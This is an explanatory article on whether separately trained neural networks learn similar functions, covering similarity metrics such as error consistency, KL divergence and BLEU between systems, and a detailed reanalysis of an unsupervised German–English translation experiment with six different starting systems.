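# Do independently trained neural networks converge to similar functions? Evidence from machine translation and the wider literature

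## What it means for two trained networks to be the same

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A training run is this whole process, from the random values to the final weights. Runs that start from different random values often reach nearly the same accuracy, but the resulting networks may still give different outputs for the same input.

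Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020), in *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?*, trained a set of German-to-English translation systems, each of which first learned from a different existing system. Two of them scored 25.0 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The matching scores don't show whether the two systems translate a given German sentence the same way, because one may lose points on rare words and the other on word order. Artetxe and colleagues therefore measured quality and similarity separately. They measured quality as BLEU against a human reference translation, and similarity as BLEU with one system's output used as the reference for another's.

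### Four senses of "the same"

Two trained networks can match in at least four ways:

- Equal accuracy: they get the same share of answers right, or the same BLEU score, on a test set.
- Equal function: they give the same output for every input. A network's function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it computes, whatever its weights.
- Equal representations: the same input produces the same pattern of activity inside both networks, on the way from input to output.
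- Equal weights: the two lists of numbers are identical.

If two networks have the same design and the same weights, they are also the same in every other sense. Networks that compute the same function have the same accuracy, but matching accuracy reveals little about whether their functions match, and matching functions reveal little about whether their weights do. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained an image classifier four times from different random starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The resulting networks correctly classified 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 per cent of the test photographs. Given only these accuracies, the first two networks could be right on nearly all the same photographs, or both be right on as few as about 17 per cent of the test set.

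Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that networks can produce similar outputs from different internal representations, and that similar representations can lead to different outputs because later layers may use them differently. In practice, all of these comparisons except the last are matters of degree. Functional similarity is how closely two networks' outputs match on the same inputs, and any measurement of it covers only the inputs tested.

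Sameness of weights is too strict a test to be useful, as a network with two neurons shows. Its input is a single number x. The first neuron computes max(0, 2x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is 3 times the first plus 5 times the second. Swapping the neurons, along with their weights, changes the incoming weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). Every position in the list of weights now holds a different number, but the output is the same for every x because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

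Li and colleagues start from the fact that reordering a trained network's neurons yields many equivalent sets of weights. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Klabunde and colleagues note that most measures of representational similarity ignore the order of neurons because of this equivalence. Whether two networks' weights match after their neurons are lined up is a harder question, which belongs with the evidence on internal features.

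### How training can have many solutions

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. For translation, the common choice is cross-entropy, which Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) used in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* as follows. The network reads the source sentence and the first words of a human translation, then assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns probability p to the actual next word, the loss grows by −log p. A probability of 1 adds nothing, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6.

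Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a small distance the opposite way. The process settles at a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further. There may be many local minima, and the one that a run reaches can depend on its starting weights.

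Even a model with two weights, a and b, can learn different functions from the same data, depending on where training starts. Suppose it predicts ax + b and has one training example, where x = 1 and the answer is 2. With squared error as the loss, every pair with a + b = 2 has zero loss. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step, and a − b stays at its starting value. A run that starts at a = 0, b = 0 ends at a = 1, b = 1, and predicts 4 at x = 3. A run that starts at a = 4, b = 0 ends at a = 3, b = −1, and predicts 8 at x = 3. The two trained models agree only at x = 1.

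If we add a second example, with the answer 4 at x = 3, only a = 1 and b = 1 fit both examples, so every starting point leads to the same function.

Large networks commonly have more weights than their training data can determine, so they are closer to the first case than to the second. Some of the surplus only allows different sets of weights to compute the same function, as with the swapped neurons, but some allows networks to fit the data equally well and still give different answers on new inputs, as with the line through a single point. Counting weights is not enough to determine how differently trained networks behave, because the count does not distinguish these two kinds of surplus or show which of the available functions gradient descent actually reaches.

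A sentence usually has several correct translations, but the training data contain only one or a few, so a translation model that generalises well will not reach zero loss. Ott and colleagues studied an English-to-French model whose uncertainty at each step, on its own training data, was about that of a choice among two and a half equally likely word pieces. The practical question is therefore how many functions come close to the lowest loss that training can reach.

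### What can differ between two runs

Most experiments on this subject change only the random seed, the number that starts a generator of random-looking numbers. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, lists what the generator controls. It typically sets the network's initial weights. It may also determine how training examples are grouped into small batches and which neurons are temporarily switched off during training, a technique called dropout.

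Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result. Bethard notes that the software library TensorFlow has a history of producing different results from identical seeds, especially on graphics processors. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that translation models for English and Irish, trained with the same seed on two different machines, differed by 1.2 BLEU points in one direction and 1.0 in the other. The training scripts also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the hardware alone.

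The random seed can have very little effect on a trained network's loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports on translation models of eight sizes, each trained with four seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss across seeds, averaged over the sizes, was below 0.006 on each of ten test sets. This is good evidence that models of the same size translated equally well, but it doesn't show whether they chose the same words.

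Besides the seed, two runs can differ in their training data, their architecture (the number, type and arrangement of layers), or their starting system. In the translation experiments, the starting system is the existing translator whose output begins the training of a new one. "Independently trained" can refer to any of these differences. Two networks that differ only in seed are only weakly independent. Two language models from rival companies differ in nearly every design choice, but their training data may include much of the same web text.

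Even random starting weights are less varied than they sound. *Combining the Predictions of Multiple Classifiers*, an early study of networks that vote together, notes that all weights are normally initialized close to zero, so gradient descent may reach only a small subset of the possible local minima. This mattered for voting, which helps most when the networks make independent errors. It also means that agreement between networks that differ only in seed may come from everything else they share. Disagreement after such a small change is a strong finding, because it shows that the data and architecture together were not enough to determine the function.

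### Translation as a test case

Translation networks are usually trained with supervision on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Parallel text is scarce because people have to produce the translations, while monolingual text, which is in one language only, is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs and 160 million monolingual German sentences.

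They used the surplus for back-translation. To improve an English-to-German translator, they had an existing German-to-English system translate real German sentences into English. Each machine translation then became the input of a training example, with the original German as the answer. This trained the network to produce German written by people, and any mistakes the machine made were only in the input. Mixing these pairs with the real ones raised the score of a single English-to-German system from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU on a 2015 news test.

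Unsupervised translation uses no parallel text. Instead, two translators, one for each direction, take turns improving by training on synthetic pairs that the other makes from monolingual text, a process called iterative back-translation. Two untrained networks would only produce nonsense for each other to train on, so the process needs a starting system. Artetxe and colleagues tried six, ranging from a commercial program built on hand-written grammar rules to a neural network trained on millions of sentence pairs. Starting from such different systems is a much harder test of convergence than changing the random seed.

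BLEU, the metric used in all this work, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with one or more human references. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, gives the example of a machine-translated sentence of 18 words, counting punctuation marks as words. The human references contain 15 of its 18 single words, 10 of its 17 pairs of neighbouring words, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, with a penalty for output that is too short. The mean here is about 0.42, or 42 on a scale of 100.

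BLEU lowers a translation's score for any wording that the references do not contain, even though good translations differ from one another. A score of 42 therefore does not mean that 42 per cent of the translation is right. The English-to-French system of Ott and colleagues scored 41.0, yet professional translators rated its output as good as or better than the human reference in 58 per cent of comparisons.

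Two systems can also get the same score with different sentences. Cutting the 18-word example wherever two neighbouring words match no pair in the references leaves eight pieces. Shuffling these pieces breaks none of the matches, so Callison-Burch and colleagues count at least 40,320 arrangements that score about as well as the original, most of them gibberish. Real translators do not shuffle their output this way, but the example shows how little a shared score against a reference constrains the output. Comparing two systems' outputs directly avoids this particular problem.

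### From equal loss to equal behaviour

Researchers in the late 1980s and early 1990s worked with small networks, where one training run might succeed and the next get stuck. Larger networks trained more reliably. By the mid-2010s, several groups had noticed that repeated runs gave very similar performance, and theorists tried to explain why.

One explanation is that local minima with high loss are rare in many dimensions. At a local minimum the loss must curve upwards in every direction. With millions of weights there are millions of directions, and at a point where the loss is still high, it is very likely that at least one of them leads down. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) made this argument using results from statistical physics about random functions. It argued that high-loss points where the gradient is zero are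 almost always saddle points, where the loss curves down in at least one direction, and that true local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by relating a simplified network to a physical model of disordered magnets. In that model, the lowest minima have losses in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number of minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Consistent with this, most minima of large networks in their experiments performed about equally well on test data. The mathematics assumes, among other things, that the inputs along different paths through the network are independent, which is false for real networks, and Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions possibly unrealistic.

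A network's loss is a single number averaged over thousands of examples, so two networks can have the same loss while making errors on different examples. Li and colleagues started from the observation that separately trained networks perform similarly, and asked whether the networks had learned largely the same internal features or radically different ones that worked equally well. Artetxe and colleagues later asked the same question about the outputs of translation models.

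In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count similarity across separately trained networks among their reasons for expecting such a theory. In one of their examples, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, so they compute nearly the same function from input to output. They also caution that, for internal representations, nobody yet knows the full range of settings in which networks converge, or how far the convergence goes.

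## How similarity of behaviour is measured

A measure of functional similarity summarises in one number how alike two networks' outputs are on the same inputs. Some measures compare the answers the networks choose, some compare the probabilities they assign, and the usual measure for translation compares wording. Nearly all also depend on how good the networks are, so the same number can mean different things for weak and strong networks.

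### Raw agreement

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to measure the share of inputs on which they choose the same class. Many papers instead report the share on which they choose different classes, called disagreement, churn or jitter. Both figures can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

Accuracy limits how much two classifiers can disagree, whatever they have learned. Suppose two classifiers sort images into ten classes, and each is right on 90 per cent of them. Even if their errors never fall on the same image, they disagree on only 20 per cent, so they must agree on at least 80 per cent.

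Klabunde and colleagues describe two simple ways to adjust the disagreement rate for accuracy. Suppose two classifiers each get 10 per cent of the images wrong and disagree on 7 per cent. The first method divides the disagreement by one classifier's error rate, which gives 0.7. The second rescales it so that 0 is the least disagreement these error rates allow (0 per cent) and 1 is the most (20 per cent), which gives 0.35. Neither method measures how often two unrelated classifiers would agree by chance.

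High agreement between pairs can also hide a lot of variation in a larger group. Suppose each of ten networks is the only one to give a different output on a separate 3.5 per cent of the inputs. Every pair then agrees on 93 per cent of the inputs, but all ten agree on only 65 per cent.

### Correcting for chance

If the two classifiers' errors are independent and each error is equally likely to fall on any of the nine wrong classes, the classifiers agree on about 81.1 per cent of the images. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, and they pick the same wrong class in a ninth of those cases, which adds about 0.1 percentage points.

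Chance-corrected agreement is the share of the remaining room for agreement that two systems actually fill:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. For an observed 93 per cent, the score is (0.93 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.63. Independent classifiers score 0, and classifiers that always agree score 1. The same 93 per cent leads to very different scores at other accuracies:

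| Accuracy of each classifier | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected score if they agree on 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50.0% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 64.4% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 90.3% | 0.28 |
| 96.5% | 93.1% | −0.02 |

If two classifiers are each 70 per cent accurate and agree on 93 per cent of inputs, they must make most of the same mistakes, choosing the same wrong class. If each were 96.5 per cent accurate, they would agree on at least 93 per cent of inputs even if they had no mistakes in common.

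*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score in terms of copying. Two equally accurate classifiers would score 0.63 if one copied the other's answer on 63 per cent of the inputs and answered independently on the rest. In the example, copying accounts for 63 percentage points of agreement and chance matches on the remaining 37 per cent of inputs add 30, for a total of 93 per cent.

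Error consistency is the best-known score of this kind. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. It depends only on whether each choice was right, not on which class was chosen. Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 82 per cent for two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate.

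Error consistency ignores which wrong class each classifier chooses, and this can make a large difference. If two classifiers fail on the same 100 images out of 1,000 but give the same wrong answer on only 30 of them, they choose the same class on 930 images. The score based on their choices is then 0.63, while their error consistency is 1, the maximum.

Chance correction doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. Two classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 70 per cent can reach an error consistency of at most 0.41, even if the better one fails only where the worse one does. If one classifier is perfect, the score is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing classifiers of similar accuracy. They also warn that the score is noisy. In their simulations, with a true value of 0.5 and 400 test inputs, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2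 wide. They estimate such intervals by resampling the test set many times with replacement and recalculating the score each time.

The assumption of independence also implies that all inputs are equally hard. Suppose both classifiers always get 80 per cent of the images right, and each gets the rest right half the time, independently of the other. Each is again 90 per cent accurate. They agree on 85.6 per cent of the images and score 0.24, although their mistakes on the hard images are unrelated. A score somewhat above zero may therefore only reflect some images being harder than others.

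### Comparing probabilities

Most networks give a probability to every possible answer, and keeping only the top answer discards those probabilities. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted error consistency to use them and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They designed the score for language models answering multiple-choice questions.

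For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is c_obs, the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. If each model puts all its probability on one answer, this is the calculation in the worked example, and the score is again 0.63.

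The score is harder to interpret when models are less confident, because even identical models score below 1. For example, a model might always give a probability of 0.9 to one of two options, and that option might be right 90 per cent of the time. Two copies of this model would have an observed agreement of 0.82 and an expected agreement of 0.705, which gives a score of only 0.39. A difference between two scores may therefore reflect confidence as well as similarity.

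Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two networks give option i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the divergence is the sum over all options of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero only if the two sets are identical, and it has no upper limit. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

The divergence can distinguish pairs of predictions that have almost the same sum of products, as two examples from Goel and colleagues show. In the first pair, one network gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 for one network, and 0.51 and 0.49 for the other. These networks choose the same answer, but the divergence is 0.89 bits. The sum of products is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for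 the second.

The divergence depends on the order of the networks, so reversing the second pair gives 2.26 bits instead of 0.89. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by averaging each network's divergence from the midpoint of their two distributions. Accuracy affects both measures, because two accurate networks put most of their probability on the same correct answers. Goel and colleagues describe it as an open problem to correct these divergences for chance agreement while keeping their mathematical advantages.

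A language model's possible outputs are whole texts, and there are too many to add up. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, therefore estimate the divergence from 10,000 texts. They take the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to each text, then subtract that model's average over all texts and that text's average over all models. The mean squared difference between two models' adjusted values is approximately twice the divergence. Dividing by the average text length gives bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter.

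They also measured the divergence for known changes, which makes other figures easier to interpret. Models that differed only in random seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Reducing the precision of a model's weights to 8 bits produced a median divergence of 0.44, and randomly chosen models of any type were a median of 2.2 apart. The seed figure comes from one small model design and the others from collections of popular models, so the scale is only a rough guide.

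### BLEU between systems

A translation network outputs whole sentences, so exact match is usually too strict a test of similarity. In *Data Diversification*, Nguyen, Joty and colleagues (2019) trained three English-to-German and three German-to-English networks. Within each direction, the networks differed only in their random start. All six translated the training text, and the results were added to the original sentence pairs. About 14 per cent of the combined pairs were duplicates. If the three networks in each direction had always produced identical translations, the share would have been at least 57 per cent.

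BLEU between systems, the measure that Artetxe and colleagues used, gives partial credit for shared wording. To describe a group of k systems, *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) averages over all ordered pairs:

similarity = (1 / (k(k − 1))) × the sum of BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all i ≠ j

where yᵢ is the output of system i.

Because the measure is based on BLEU, it doesn't take meaning into account. Removing the "not" from the middle of a twelve-word translation can reverse its meaning, but BLEU between the two versions is still about 74. Translations with the same meaning can score much lower. Ott and colleagues give an example in which a French sentence about an election starts with either "Ce choix" or "Cette élection". One noun is masculine and the other feminine, so the pronoun and the participle later in the sentence change too, and several matches are lost because of one word choice.

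### Many good translations

Most sentences have many correct translations. Ott and colleagues found that one English sentence, a note that the president had cut off a speaker, appeared almost 800 times in a set of parliamentary records, with 36 different French translations. They also collected ten new human translations for each of 500 test sentences in French and German. The human translations had BLEU scores of only 44.8 in French and 34.0 in German when scored against each other.

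Comparing a system with a single reference can therefore make it look much further from human translation than it is. On the French sentences, one system scored 41.6 against the usual reference and 81.5 against the ten new references together. Two excellent systems could likewise each be close to a different human translator but not very close to each other.

The way a translation system picks its output can hide much of the variety in its possible translations. This step, called decoding, turns the network's next-word probabilities into a sentence. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, while beam search keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step to find a likely whole sentence. If two systems both give one wording a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, their outputs match 52 per cent of the time when they sample, but always match when both choose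 the likelier wording.

Ott and colleagues replaced selected words in the training data with one of two substitutes, at a known rate. Sampling reproduced that rate, while beam search overused the more common substitute. In *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024), Luo, Cherry and Foster found a similar pattern in grammar. Across three language pairs, machine translations followed the structure of the source sentence more closely than human translations did, a difference they attribute to beam search. The bias was strongest where the training data followed the source's structure about half the time. Two systems that use beam search may therefore make the same choice when the training data is evenly split.

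Artetxe and colleagues used beam search to produce their test translations, so their similarity figures compare the systems' top-ranked translations. They don't show whether the systems assign similar probabilities to other possible translations.

### Similarity rises with quality

Two systems that both come closer to the reference also come closer to each other. If each matches half of the reference's words, independently of the other, both will have the reference's word in about a quarter of the positions. If each improves to 70 per cent, that share rises to 49 per cent, though neither system has influenced the other.

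In the English-to-German translation experiment, the average similarity between systems rose from 24.3 BLEU at the start to 42.9 at the end. Average quality also rose, from 18.1 to 22.4. Similarity rose much more than quality, but we cannot simply subtract one rise from the other, because there is no standard formula for how much similarity a given gain in quality should produce.

Low similarity can also mislead, because bad translations differ from one another in many ways. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019) therefore measured quality and similarity together for systems that offer several translations of each sentence. Low quality with low similarity suggests that some outputs are poor. High quality with very high similarity suggests that all the outputs are close to one reference. Shen and colleagues consider it ideal for a system to have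 high quality and about as much overlap as there is between human translators.

### What to compare a similarity figure with

Repeated runs of one system with different seeds show how much behaviour varies because of the seed alone. If final systems trained from different starting systems resembled each other as closely as repeated runs from a single one, the choice of starting system would have had no measurable effect. Artetxe and colleagues trained only one final system in each translation direction from each starting system, so their experiment lacks this comparison.

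Translation systems may overlap more because they have improved. One way to estimate this effect is to compare the final systems in the experiment with systems that have the same BLEU score but were trained by another method. If the final systems overlapped more with each other than the comparison systems did, their shared training procedure would be a more likely explanation than their quality.

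The overlap between human translations shows how much similarity the task itself requires. The final English-to-German systems had an average similarity of 42.9, compared with 34.0 between people on a sample from the same news test. Good translation does not require as much overlap as the systems show, so they must share tendencies that correct translation does not require. Beam search may account for some of these, and comparisons across seeds or between matched systems are needed to find out how much.

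Human baselines are useful for images too. Geirhos and colleagues measured an error consistency of 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. Pairs of people scored 0.33 on the same test, so inconsistency among people does not fully explain the low figure.

### Inputs outside the test set

Two networks may agree on a test set because its inputs are easy. Klabunde and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. In the study by Geirhos and colleagues, people and networks were both about 96 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, which left few mistakes to compare, so the researchers added silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks that agree on ordinary photographs could disagree on these pictures if one relies on shape and the other on texture.

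Raw agreement on a test set does not guarantee agreement on harder inputs. Two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate must agree on at least 80 per cent of the images, but if their accuracy falls to 50 per cent on harder images, they could disagree on every one. Chance-corrected scores have to be recalculated for the new inputs, which requires knowing the correct answers, so they cannot be used for images that belong to none of the classes.

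Kullback–Leibler divergence between language models depends on the texts used to estimate it. Kishino and colleagues got very consistent results from different random samples of one large collection, but did not test other kinds of text.

BLEU between two systems needs no human reference, so researchers could compute it on any text that both systems can take as input. Without a reference, though, they could mistake a shared failure for shared skill. In 2.9 per cent of its outputs with a typical beam search, the English-to-French model that Ott and colleagues studied copied the English sentence instead of translating it. Two systems that both copied an unfamiliar sentence would score 100 against each other. Artetxe and colleagues trained their final systems on news and tested them on news, so their results don't show how similar the systems would be on a contract or a medical record.

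## The translation experiment with six different starting systems

Iterative back-translation needs a starting system, and much research on unsupervised translation has tried to improve it. Artetxe and colleagues tested how much the starting system matters. They ran the same training procedure six times between German and English, with the same network design and news text, and changed only the starting system.

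The study appeared in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2020. Artetxe and colleagues' research group lists the online manuscript as a preprint of that article, so the two versions count as one experiment rather than a result and its replication.

### The six starting systems

Each starting system translates in both directions. The six were:

- a commercial rule-based program
- a neural network trained on the full parallel text
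- a neural network trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs
- a statistical system trained on the full parallel text
- a statistical system trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs
- a statistical system trained without any parallel text

The rule-based program analyses the German sentence, looks up the words in a dictionary and assembles an English sentence. It does not learn from existing translations.

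A statistical system works from a phrase table, which is a long list of short word sequences with their possible translations and a probability for each. To translate a sentence, it tries many ways of cutting the sentence into phrases, translating the phrases and ordering them. It gives each attempt a score:

score = w₁ log P(phrases) + w₂ log P(fluency) + w₃ log P(word order) + …

The fluency term comes from a model of the target language, and the numbers w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each term counts. Because these systems process only a few neighbouring words at a time, they have trouble with a German verb at the far end of its sentence.

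It is less obvious how anyone could fill a phrase table without a single translated sentence. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, begin with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word or short phrase, computed from the words that tend to appear around it. They compute embeddings separately for each language, then use a program called VecMap to line up the two sets so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. For each phrase e they take the 100 closest phrases in the other language and turn closeness into probability:

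P(f | e) = exp(cos(e, f) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(e, f′) / τ)

Here cos(e, f) is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise, and the sum runs over all the candidates f′. A smaller τ gives the closest candidate a higher probability. With τ = 0.1 and two candidates whose cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

This method confuses names that occur in similar contexts. An older system of the same type translated "Sunday Telegraph" as "The Times of London". *An Effective Approach* therefore adds a bonus for similar spelling. It then translates text into the other language and back, and adjusts the weights w to recover the original wording while keeping the intermediate text fluent. After three more rounds of refining a shared phrase table using both translation directions, the system scored 20.1 BLEU from German to English and 15.8 from English to German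 on a 2014 news test.

The six starting systems therefore make different kinds and numbers of mistakes. They are not fully independent, though. The neural and statistical systems trained on the full parallel text learned from the same human translations, which explains some of the wording they share.

### The handover

The final systems are neural networks, one for each direction. They start with no ability to translate, and the starting system teaches them.

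The German-to-English network learns from real English sentences that an English-to-German system has translated into German. At first, the English-to-German half of the starting system produces these translations. As training goes on, the English-to-German network gradually takes over from it.

Artetxe and colleagues took the schedule for this from the earlier recipe. Training runs for 60 iterations. In each iteration, each network makes one pass over N = 1,000,000 synthetic sentence pairs. The number of pairs that come from the starting system at iteration t is

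N_init = N · max(0, 1 − t/a)

with a = 30. The opposite neural network supplies the rest.

| Iteration t | Pairs from the starting system | Pairs from the opposite network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 30 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The max in the formula keeps the number at zero after iteration 30, so the starting system supplies no pairs in the second half of training. Counting the first iteration as t = 0, it supplies 15.5 million of the 60 million pairs that each network sees, or about 26 per cent.

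The starting system can still influence training after it is no longer used. Each iteration continues training the same network instead of restarting from random weights, so what the network learned early on is overwritten only gradually. The network for the opposite translation direction also learned from the starting system and may pass on some of that system's tendencies.

All six runs used the same large version of the Transformer, the standard network design for translation, and the same monolingual news text. In *An Effective Approach*, this text was a collection of articles from 2007 to 2013 with about 1.6 billion German and 2.1 billion English tokens (words and punctuation marks). In the paper's recipe, the networks generate half of their synthetic sentences by taking the most probable word at each step and the other half by drawing words at random according to their probabilities.

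### Quality came closer together

The standard deviation of the German-to-English scores, a measure of their spread, fell from 5.6 BLEU points for the starting systems to 1.7 for the final ones, a drop of about 70 per cent.

The final systems were reasonably good for their time, averaging 26.9 BLEU from German to English and 22.4 from English to German. On the 2014 news test, the best systems in that year's translation contest had scored 29.0 and 20.6, with full use of parallel text. The comparison is rough because BLEU depends on how the scoring script splits text into words. *An Effective Approach* reports 22.5 with one script and 21.2 with another for the same English-to-German translations.

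The strongest starting system, the neural network trained on the full parallel text, scored 32.5 from German to English, but the final system trained from it scored 29.6. Training pulled the scores together from both sides, raising the weak ones and lowering the strongest, rather than simply improving every run until it reached a ceiling. The final system was trained only on the output of its starting system and later that of another network, never on the human translations that had made the starting system so good.

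Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the quality of the starting system affects the final one, but that the effect is relatively small. They recommend that researchers work on the training loop instead, since improving the starting system brings little gain. This seems right as a description of the overall trend, but not every difference was small. Two of the final German-to-English systems scored 25.0, which is 4.6 points below the best, and translation papers regularly report much smaller gains as progress.

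### Wording came closer too

The more important result is the BLEU between systems.

| Average BLEU | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Between starting systems | 28.2 | 24.3 |
| Between final systems | 49.3 | 42.9 |
| Final systems against the human reference | 26.9 | 22.4 |

Overlap between the systems rose by 21.1 points in one direction and 18.6 in the other. Higher quality would explain some of the increase, but the last row of the table suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. If the systems resembled one another only because each had come closer to the human translation, they would overlap less with each other than with that translation. Instead, the overlap between systems is nearly twice as large as their overlap with the human translation.

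The starting systems already overlapped with each other more than with the reference, but by a much smaller margin. From English to German, the difference was 6.2 points, compared with 20.5 for the final systems. So during training the systems came to share a good deal of wording that the human translator did not use. Beam search may account for some of this shared wording.

From German to English, the similarity between each starting system and the final system it taught averaged 30.7, barely above the 28.2 between unrelated starting systems. The final systems were much closer to each other, at 49.3, so what they had in common did not come from copying their own teachers' wording.

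The six systems still gave quite different translations. From English to German, their average overlap of 42.9 is higher than that between human translators but far lower than what Shen and colleagues found within a single network. On 500 sentences of the 2014 news test, the ten most probable translations from that network's beam search averaged 73.0 against each other, and such alternatives usually differ only in their last few words. Artetxe and colleagues' phrase "a similar solution" is fair if it means a shared tendency, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the six systems are identical.

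### How much of the start survives

The standard deviations show that most of the difference in quality disappears, but they don't show whether the remaining difference is related to the starting systems. The final scores might differ by 1.7 points by chance, in which case a poor start would be as likely as a good one to lead to the best result.

A regression can separate these possibilities. The published study does not include one, but a straight line fitted to the six pairs of German-to-English scores, predicting the final score from the starting score, has a slope of about 0.27. The correlation is about 0.90. These values are consistent with the spreads given above, because the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations (0.90 × 1.7 / 5.6 ≈ 0.27).

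With this slope, if one starting system is 10 BLEU points better than another, the line predicts a final system only 2.7 points better. Better starting systems still tend to lead to better final systems, even after 30 iterations in which the starting system took no part. The squared correlation is 0.81, so starting quality accounts for about four fifths of the variance among the final scores.

The slope is estimated from only six points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, by the usual formula, runs from about 0.1 to 0.45. This excludes both 1, which would mean that initial differences survive in full, and 0, which would mean that they vanish completely. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the six systems are unrelated, and some of them learned from the same parallel text.

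Another limitation of the regression is that it uses the score of the starting system's German-to-English half, while the German-to-English network learned from the English-to-German half. A system that is good in one direction is usually good in the other, so this shouldn't change the overall trend, but it might change the exact slope.

The final scores typically lie less than one point from the line, and repeated runs of a single translation system can easily differ by that much. The results therefore give no sign that the kind of starting system, such as rule-based or statistical, matters once starting quality is taken into account. It could still affect the wording of the translations without changing the scores.

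### Later tests of the same idea

The closest later test is in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, by Han, Babuschkin and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They translated between English and French using language models from the GPT-3 family, which were already trained on large amounts of internet text. They first trained each model on synthetic translations, then ran 40 iterations of back-translation, in which one model handled both directions.

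The synthetic translations came from one of two sources. In one version, the model itself produced them, after seeing three example translations in its prompt. In the other, the full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced them. This led to starting points of very different quality. These are the English-to-French scores before and after the 40 iterations:

| Weights in the model | Taught by itself | Taught by GPT-3 | Gap before | Gap after | Share of gap left |
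|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.9 → 30.5 | 34.7 → 35.6 | 26.8 | 5.1 | 19% |
| 350 million | 29.8 → 36.5 | 36.3 → 37.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 760 million | 33.6 → 37.6 | 38.9 → 38.9 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 34.7 → 39.1 | 39.1 → 39.8 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 15% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction and division. From French to English, between 9 and 18 per cent of the gap remained. The German experiment gave a fairly similar slope of 0.27, though its languages, networks and starting methods were all different. In all eight of these comparisons, the system with the better start also finished slightly ahead.

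The strongest starts again gained little or lost ground. The largest model taught by GPT-3 fell from 36.5 to 36.0 from French to English.

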